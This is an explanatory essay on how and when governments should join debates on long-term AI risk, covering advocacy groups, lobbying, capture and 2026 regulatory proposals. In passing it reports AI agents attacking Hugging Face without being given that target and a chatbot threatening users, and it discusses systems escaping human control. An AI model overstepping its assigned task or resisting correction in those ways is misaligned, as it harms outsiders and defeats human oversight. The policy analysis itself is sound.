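# When and how governments should join the debate on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence

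## Who has set the agenda on long-term AI risk

The long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are possible large-scale harms from AI systems more capable than today's. The main one is loss of human control, in which people build a system that pursues goals they did not intend and cannot correct it or switch it off. Writers on the subject usually also include deliberate misuse, such as using a model to design a biological weapon. The name dates from the 2000s, when most people who thought about such systems expected them to be decades away. Few of them would give that estimate now. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build AI agents. In September 2026, he worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

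Research institutes, foundations and campaign groups began the discussion of these risks, and AI companies later joined. For about two decades, these private groups set most of the agenda. Setting the agenda means deciding which questions people discuss, in what terms and with which options, before anyone decides the answers. A group can do this without winning a vote or holding office. Only governments can make rules that bind everyone, but most joined the discussion late, after these groups had developed a vocabulary and a list of remedies.

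It is hard to decide when governments should join the debate and in what role. The officials who would have to act know less about AI systems than the companies that build them do, and a rule written too early may target the wrong problem.

### Some terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Lawmakers who want to regulate only such models need a way to pick them out, and most have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For language models a common estimate is

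$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union's AI Act puts its line for extra duties at 10²⁵, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶.

A compute threshold is practical because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities can be tested. It also exempts small firms, which cannot afford training runs of that size. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, while the threshold written into law stays fixed. Amodei himself now prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI's summary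 of his November 2026 proposals, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. It matters to governments because it could shorten the time they have to react, and because the early stages look like ordinary office automation, in which engineers let a model write code and then let it choose the experiments. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the process was starting to happen across the industry.

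A government can take part in six ways, which differ a good deal in what they demand of it:

- It can listen. The White House held public workshops on AI in 2016.
- It can fund research. The US National Science Foundation opened a grant programme on the safety of learning systems in 2023, with some of the money coming from a private foundation, Open Philanthropy.
- It can build its own expertise, as Britain did in 2023 with an institute whose staff test advanced models.
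- It can require disclosure. California obliges the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.
- It can approve or block systems. China makes providers of public chatbots pass a security assessment before release.
- It can negotiate with other states. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023.

### From the first institutes to the open letters

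Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with two donors. Its first aim was to quickly bring about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making it safe. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

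These organizations were small and relied heavily on private donors. They gained influence through books, above all Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and through personal connections. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. From quite early on, some of the people who worried about the technology also went on to build it, so "the safety community" and "the industry" were hard to separate cleanly in 2010 and still are in 2026.

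The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, brought this circle together with mainstream computer science. In January 2015 it gathered academics and company researchers in Puerto Rico, away from the press. Thousands of people then signed an open letter that called for AI research aimed at benefit as well as capability, but did not call for regulation. The organisers attached a paper by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which set out a research agenda. The paper sorts the technical work under four headings: verification (whether engineers built the system right), validity (whether they built the right system), security (against tampering) and control (whether people can still fix a system after it has begun to run). It also lists questions for economists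 and lawyers. Elon Musk gave $10 million, and by July 2015 the institute had awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 teams.

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, an industry body that civil-society groups later joined. It dealt mostly with nearer-term issues, such as fairness and transparency. Its influence is doubtful. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change the attitude of member companies.

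In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had met in 1975 to set rules for their own experiments. The organisers collected candidate principles from existing reports, had participants debate and redraft them in small groups, and kept only those that at least 90 percent of attendees supported. Of the 23 principles adopted, five concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and five "longer-term issues", including a call for strict safety and control measures on systems that recursively improve or copy themselves. Only one mentions policy-makers, recommending a "constructive and healthy exchange" between them and researchers. The 90 percent threshold favoured uncontroversial principles, and one giving a public agency power over the attendees would probably not have passed. Still, the principles called for controls on recursive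 self-improvement nine years before company heads asked for a law about it.

The letters of 2023 had a different audience. In March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a call for all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, but no company paused. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

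In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement named no remedy and nobody who should act, which surely helped to get those signatures. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Only states could enforce such a ban. Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

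### How private groups reach governments

Research funding works slowly but probably matters most. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Such funding determines which questions have specialists. For *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (December 2026), AP asked outside analysts how Congress might legislate, and one of them was an associate director of the Georgetown centre. A donor's choice in 2019 had helped determine who was available to comment seven years later. This was not improper, and Congress would be worse informed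 without the centre.

Open letters are cheaper and quicker to produce. They work mainly by making a view respectable. A minister who would not raise human extinction on her own can cite the professors who signed. But the letters contain little detail, so someone still has to draft the legal provisions.

Private groups also help write legislation. In California, an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill by bringing it to a legislator and helping to write and defend it. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the state's SB 1047 in 2024.

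Other groups supply people. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in 2023 (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*) that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon denied that it promotes any particular policy. Its defenders make a fair point that Congress had hardly any technical staff of its own working on AI. The critics in Bordelon's article also make a fair point, because fellows can bring a view of which risks are serious without being told to.

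Companies have also shaped the agenda, less obviously, through their safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised that if a model showed a certain dangerous ability, the company would have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own versions. California's 2025 law, SB 53, then required large developers to write and publish similar frameworks, turning a format the companies had invented into a legal duty while still letting them fill in the content. There is some reason to doubt what this duty achieves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will, if necessary, submit one text to the state and work from another.

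Conventional lobbying has also grown. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted more than 450 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. Campaign money followed through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate.

Two networks competed to influence the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules. Public First wants stricter ones, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it goes to elections. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*,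 Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million, so AI spending was large for a single issue but did not dominate the election.

The two networks spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law, was running for Congress. Sledge, working from federal records, counted $21.3 million from the networks in that race, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Bores lost, but OpenAI's employees protested so much over his defeat that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's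 17, but these win rates are mostly uninformative because many of Leading the Future's winners held safe seats. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor, who then came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders oppose. The money may have more effect when it is used to block legislation, since, as NDTV Profit notes, a federal bill has to pass both chambers and escape a veto, and opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages.

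### The evidence on capture

Regulatory capture is the shaping of public rules to serve the firms or groups they are meant to govern. The most direct study of it in this field is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). They asked 17 AI policy experts which outcomes in the United States would count as capture, which industry actors were influencing policy, and how. Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by advocacy (13), the capture of academic research (10) and the management of information (9). Seven experts mentioned the influence of the industry's status on officials, and seven mentioned the industry's influence on the media.

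The study draws on only seventeen interviews, and it records what informed people believe about influence without tracing any clause of any law back to a company. It is useful because it shows that most of these experts feared capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that attends to some goals and neglects others. The more common accusation in public argument is the opposite, that big companies want heavy rules to crush small ones. Both can be true of different companies, and the two rival super PAC networks suggest that they are.

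### Whose questions

An older complaint is about who took part in setting the agenda. Within weeks of the Asilomar meeting, Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, two scholars of science policy, published *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (2017) in the Guardian. They argued that even a well-meaning gathering of experts and technology leaders is a poor substitute for public debate. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, was still making a version of this complaint in 2025. On this view, a narrow and wealthy group chose the questions, and its choice drew attention away from people whom AI systems already harm, for instance through biased software in hiring or policing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made much the same criticism of the 2023 pause letter.

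The critics are making two claims that need different evidence. The first, that the group was narrow and wealthy, seems hard to dispute given the names and sums above. The evidence is weaker for the second, that the group's concerns crowded out others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw headlines about catastrophic risk, while others saw different headlines or none. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms, which remained the larger worry.

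The experiments measure what individuals care about on one occasion. Parliamentary time and foundation budgets are scarcer than citizens' concern, so one cause could still crowd out the other in parliaments and foundations. But some remedies serve both causes. Independent audits and compulsory incident reports would help people who fear biased hiring tools as well as those who fear runaway AI agents, so the two camps have little reason to compete over these measures.

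The first claim still needs an answer. Even if people can worry about both kinds of harm, it matters that donors and company founders chose the long-term questions without any public involvement.

### The companies ask the state in

During 2026, several of the private bodies began asking governments to take over part of the job. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In July, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" popularized the term "pacing", which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, by agreement or by law.

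Amodei took up the phrase in September. Two things had changed his mind, he wrote: models were now speeding up the making of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked the company Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and that the United States seek coordination with authoritarian governments too. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once. For the agreement among companies he wanted government support, because some forms of it are "legally challenging". (Competitors who agree to hold back a product are liable to run into antitrust law.)

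On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control. The government could then block a release, and could also block training or use inside the company.
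- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory for all frontier companies.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors during a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days.
- A public agency would set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching progress in safety.

Amodei argues that compulsion is needed because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Anthropic meanwhile adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

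Hours later OpenAI answered with *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman, Brockman and the company. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because even a well-meaning system could escape control if nobody can follow what it does. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, as a yardstick alongside other tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan relies on standards agreed among laboratories, gives governments no specific role and leaves open who would check compliance. Brockman had spent part of the same year funding a campaign for light federal rules, and an agreement among laboratories is at least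 consistent with that.

Critics were saying that such calls protect incumbents well before the November essays. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring post about Sacks, quotes him making the argument more fully in August 2026. He said that compulsory testing before release would put every model in a queue, slow American companies down and let China win the race. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a newspaper column, cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new trunk carrier into the American airline market. Some people outside the right share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s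 a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but also doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Amodei's plan only partly fits the charge. In passages that thezvi quotes, he says that states should be free to exceed the federal standard and that meeting it should not shield a company from liability. A company seeking to protect itself would normally want the opposite on both points. The plan's duties would fall only on frontier companies, but a challenger would become one just as it started to threaten the leaders. It would then face evaluators, waiting periods and a licensing process that the leaders had helped design and could more easily afford. Amodei also wants the government to stop rivals, particularly Chinese ones, from training on the outputs of American models, which would benefit Anthropic whether or not it improved safety.

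The motive behind the essay does not settle much. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes that the essay came two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that the shares rose more than 10 percent that day. The rise is weak evidence that investors expected protection from competitors, because the shares had slumped the week before and Reuters had just reported that the company was about to announce something on encryption. The airline case suggests looking instead at the grounds on which a regulator may refuse a newcomer. The old board could refuse one because the market already had enough airlines. A testing agency that may refuse only on evidence of danger, and must publish its reasons, would be harder to use against new competitors. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process", but most of the protection would depend on details that nobody has yet written.

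Others find the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports the response of Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently. No major AI company has proposed a similar ban.

That bill is one sign that, as of December 2026, private associations no longer decide whether governments discuss long-term risk. Voters are a large part of the reason. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and in an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters expected it to do society more harm than good. Private groups have much more influence over which policies governments consider. The leading ideas in Congress, as AP lists them, are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency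 rules. Versions of all four had circulated among institutes and companies for years, and most closely resemble one of Amodei's five points. The White House accord of September, the only federal arrangement that the heads of the companies have signed, is voluntary.

Private bodies also still hold most of the knowledge. Even the embedded evaluators, which the plan includes to give outsiders a view inside the companies, would come from organisations such as METR, a private non-profit that tests AI models, and would depend on the companies for access. thezvi reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in since September but have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

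## Why states may have to join, and the case for waiting

The argument that states must take part in decisions about long-term risk has four premises: that the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with AI companies, that competing companies cannot hold back alone, that decisions of this size need public consent, and that governments have powers private evaluators lack. For example, a company can tell an evaluator it invited to leave, but it cannot send away a government inspector who is there by law. Someone can accept some of these premises and reject the rest, and they justify different amounts of state action.

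### Harm to people outside the market

Customers can complain about a bad product or stop buying it, but a patient whose hospital is disabled by an AI-assisted cyberattack has no contract with the developer and never chose the risk. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it because other people bear it.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, identified three features of frontier models that make the problem worse. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is on sale, and models can spread quickly to people who get round the safeguards. They concluded that self-regulation was a useful start but probably not enough. Several of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so this case for state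 involvement came partly from the companies.

An executive would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, which gives him some reason to be careful. But he bears only his own share of the loss and keeps a large share of the profit, so he may accept a gamble that most other people would refuse.

Courts already make companies pay for some harms to strangers, and the threat of a lawsuit encourages care beforehand, so an externality alone does not show that a country needs a regulator. Lawsuits work badly for the largest risks, though, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets, and a bad enough disaster may leave no working court. The existence of an externality therefore supports binding measures that apply before the harm, such as compulsory insurance, a tax or safety rules, but it does not help much in choosing among them.

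### Restraint among competitors

Suppose two companies would each accept a three-month delay for safety tests if the other did the same. Each still does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, because it reaches customers first. This is the reasoning behind Amodei's claim that one defector is enough to endanger the public.

The record partly supports him. No company paused in 2023, and the waiting period Anthropic has since adopted on its own is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Companies seem able to exercise only a little restraint on their own.

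Competing AI companies could agree to slow down together if antitrust law let them. A government could grant them an exemption, which requires far less of it than running a testing agency. But an exemption would not stop a company from refusing to sign the agreement, or from signing and then cheating. Binding rules become necessary when such companies are close enough to the frontier to matter. An American rule does not bind a Chinese laboratory, so anyone who supports binding rules for this reason should also want governments to negotiate with each other.

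### Powers that only states have

Private bodies can ask for information, publish criticism and refuse to endorse a product, but they cannot order a company to hand over test results, fine it for lying or sign a treaty. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed two roles for the state that companies could not fill themselves. It would monitor frontier AI development through reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers, and it would enforce safety standards through penalties or licences.

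This premise is nearly true by definition, but it shows only that states could do something useful. It most supports compulsory disclosure, which imposes a fairly light burden and helps whether the risk turns out to be large or small. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in which researchers set out where their field agrees, observes that policymakers are often told they need scientists' help. The researchers also want governments' help, through reporting systems for frontier developers, because they cannot study risks that companies keep to themselves.

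### Public consent

The remaining premise is moral rather than economic. If a decision could change or end the lives of everyone in a country, a few founders and donors should not make it for them, however good their intentions.

American opinion leans clearly toward caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken on 24–28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while a little under half said the same of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

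Questions like these let people favour several things without choosing between them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a survey from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down and that very few wanted to stop it. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The United States could do both if China slowed down too, but otherwise it would eventually have to choose.

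Opinion also splits on who should be in charge. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach. When asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. CBS News (2026) found in May that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Much of the public therefore wants the government to control AI but does not expect the government to succeed.

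Polls are a poor substitute for consent, which people give through elections, hearings and votes. This premise most directly supports listening to the public. A legislature that debates the risks in public and then passes nothing has met the demand for consent as fully as one that passes a law. One country's voters also cannot consent for the rest of the world. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, and few of them can vote in the countries that build it.

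Someone who accepts only the premises about consent and state powers has a good case for hearings, research grants and disclosure requirements. To justify limits on training or release, she also needs to believe that the harm would fall on outsiders and that companies will not prevent it unless they are forced to.

### Reasons to hold back

The simplest reason for waiting is that the size of the risk is unknown. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which takes nearly the opposite view, quotes the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as saying that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, since no past data exist to calibrate them. An official who cannot estimate a risk cannot work out whether a rule against it is worth the burden it imposes. This is an equally serious difficulty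 for anyone who proposes a burdensome rule and anyone who claims that the risk is small.

Rules can also become tied to the technology that existed when legislators wrote them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025), a policy analyst who worked briefly in the Trump White House in 2025, describes two ways this happens with compute thresholds. The thresholds were already written when developers began to build "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Some of these models were plainly at the frontier but fell below the thresholds. Over time, the same thresholds also catch too many models, because today's frontier models will be ordinary in a few years and within reach of small firms.

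Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400 percent a year. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to produce would take 10²⁵ about a year and a half later. He would rather regulate companies than models, because companies change more slowly and their internal practices matter too.

Another worry is that the AI industry could capture a regulator. Ball also expects pressure from groups that AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and other organised professions. A single regulator with general powers would give these groups one place to lobby for delays, or for a rule that a licensed human must review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks the regulator might become too friendly to AI companies and too obstructive to everyone who wants to use their products. He argues that elected legislators should settle such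 conflicts openly instead of passing them to an agency meant to be technical.

Some of the remedies would also give the state a dangerous amount of power. One proposal is to build a monitor into AI chips to check for malicious computations. Ball objects that this would put a security weakness into every advanced chip and might let a government watch all the AI computing done on them. He also describes how American export controls on chips grew from a narrow list in 2022 into rules for data centres across the world within about two years. The Trump administration withdrew the broadest of those rules in May 2025, so controls can also be narrowed, but the example shows how quickly officials can widen a measure when people find ways round it.

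The usual answer is that doing nothing leaves the same power with a few unelected company heads. That is true, but moving it to a president wouldn't necessarily be safer. That would depend largely on whether courts could review an agency's decisions and whether the agency had to publish its reasons.

The last objection concerns military competition. The United States and China both expect AI to matter in war, and any American rule that slows development might give an advantage to a rival that ignores the rule. "In AI development, every month matters," Ball writes, and he fears that one bad court ruling could delay the industry by more than a month. President Trump has resisted a slowdown for similar reasons.

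How much a month matters depends on how far behind the rival is and how easily it can copy or steal the leader's work. The argument also assumes that the leading country controls what it has built. If it might lose control, it could also be the first to suffer an accident. A government that wants the most capable model for its armed forces has a conflict of interest when it also decides whether that model is too dangerous, which is a reason to keep some evaluators outside the government.

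### Private regulators that compete

Ball's own proposal is meant to produce enforceable standards without a single regulator. A legislature would set up a commission whose main task would be to license private regulators with technical skill and independence from the industry. Each regulator would write its own safety standards. An AI company could choose one of them, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the company for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

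The protection is valuable because developers might otherwise face many such lawsuits. Ball thinks these suits would be a mistake. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he expects AI to become the same basic kind of service. If courts held developers liable, juries with no special knowledge would set the first safety standards as they ruled on individual accidents.

Competition is meant to keep costs down and encourage new methods, including the use of AI to monitor AI. The danger is that companies would all choose the most lenient regulator. Ball's safeguard against this is a collective penalty. If the commission finds that a private regulator has been negligent, it can withdraw the regulator's licence, and every company that regulator certified loses its protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax regulator, because another client's disaster could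 expose it to lawsuits.

Withdrawing a regulator's licence may be too severe a penalty to use. If most of the industry had chosen the same regulator, all those companies would lose protection on the same day, and a commission under political pressure would look for reasons not to act. Credit-rating agencies set a discouraging precedent before the 2008 financial crisis, when they competed for business from the banks whose products they rated and gave high ratings to bad products.

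The reward is also poorly suited to long-term risk. Ball sensibly leaves companies fully liable when their own use of a model goes wrong, for instance when a model escapes from a test and attacks strangers. A certificate therefore gives a company no extra protection from liability for the kind of accident that most worries people who fear loss of control, and a company concerned mainly with that risk could stay out. The plan still depends on a state to license, investigate and grant immunity, so it is better understood as another form of state participation than as an alternative to it.

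### Resilience

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They think this will leave time to notice harms and respond. They oppose drastic interventions, mainly attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. They argue that such a policy fails as soon as one model leaks, and that until then it concentrates power and gives everyone else less reason to prepare.

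They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb and correct harm from any source. Examples include stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and research that reduces uncertainty. Most of this would be worth having even if the worst fears about AI proved groundless, a point White House officials also made in 2016.

Resilience works by learning from failures, so it needs failures that people survive. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that this record made warnings easier to neglect. Slow adoption also does not protect against harm that begins inside a developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were OpenAI's own, and their attack did not depend on the rest of the economy reorganising first. Supporters of resilience and supporters of regulation disagree over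 licences and bans, but both want incident reports. Companies will probably not file the embarrassing ones unless a law requires them to.

### Two dilemmas of timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology's course early on, but do not yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, businesses, habits and investments have formed around it and changing it is difficult. In 1900, for example, a city could have planned its streets to limit car traffic, but few people foresaw the need. By 1960 the need was obvious, but the suburbs had already been built.

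Because early decisions will often be wrong, Collingridge advised regulators to choose ones that are easy to correct and to watch closely for signs of error. This suggests that governments should judge an early rule by how easily they can revise it, as well as by how good it looks when it passes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about risks emerges slowly. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

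The two dilemmas overlap, but Collingridge had in mind a technology that stays roughly the same while people learn about it. AI models may change faster than anyone can study them. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangerous ones, three years of evidence about GPT-4 would have been a poor basis for rules on its successors. In that case, waiting would not reliably give governments the knowledge they were waiting for.

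### How much evidence a rule needs

This disagreement became a public dispute in 2024, when Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines.

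Casper and colleagues replied that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it to accumulate will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they find, because the documents could turn up in court. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and the industry employs or funds many of them.

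Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about the work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the process rule will produce the missing evidence.

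They list fifteen measures, including a government institute, registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and Britain only one. They also defend compute thresholds for this purpose. If a threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, its developer has to fill in some extra forms. They consider this burden negligible compared with the risks.

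The paper may understate the problems with documentation duties. It does not estimate what compliance would cost, and a company can meet such a duty without revealing much, as Anthropic's separate compliance document for California's law, which Mowshowitz criticised, suggests. Ball makes a similar complaint about rules that require businesses to assess the risks of the AI tools they use. He says these rules add paperwork without settling what responsible use looks like.

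Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and pointed out that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not list. Undisclosed interests are fair to raise, but they do not determine whether the argument is wrong.

The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani and his co-authors now also want governments to require more disclosure about safety practices, encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They remain more sceptical of compute thresholds. Hardly anyone in this dispute now argues that governments should do nothing while they wait, but the two sides still disagree about what evidence a government should need before it forbids something.

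### An economic model of going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) asked how quickly a society should adopt a promising technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. A disaster may occur, after which every sector still using the new technology does damage in proportion to its capability. Some sectors will then be unable to switch back. As long as no disaster occurs, people gradually become more confident that none will.

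A planner who cares about everyone should switch a sector over when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is today's gain, where Q_O and Q_N are the productive quality of the old and new technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket adds up the output lost and the net damage over all later years, where δ is the size of the damage, g_O and g_N are the two growth rates, and ρ is the planner's discount rate.

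The best path for adopting the new technology starts slowly and speeds up as a disaster comes to seem less likely. In one numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster would lower that chance to about 8 percent. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6 percent and almost 60 when it grows at 3.8 percent.

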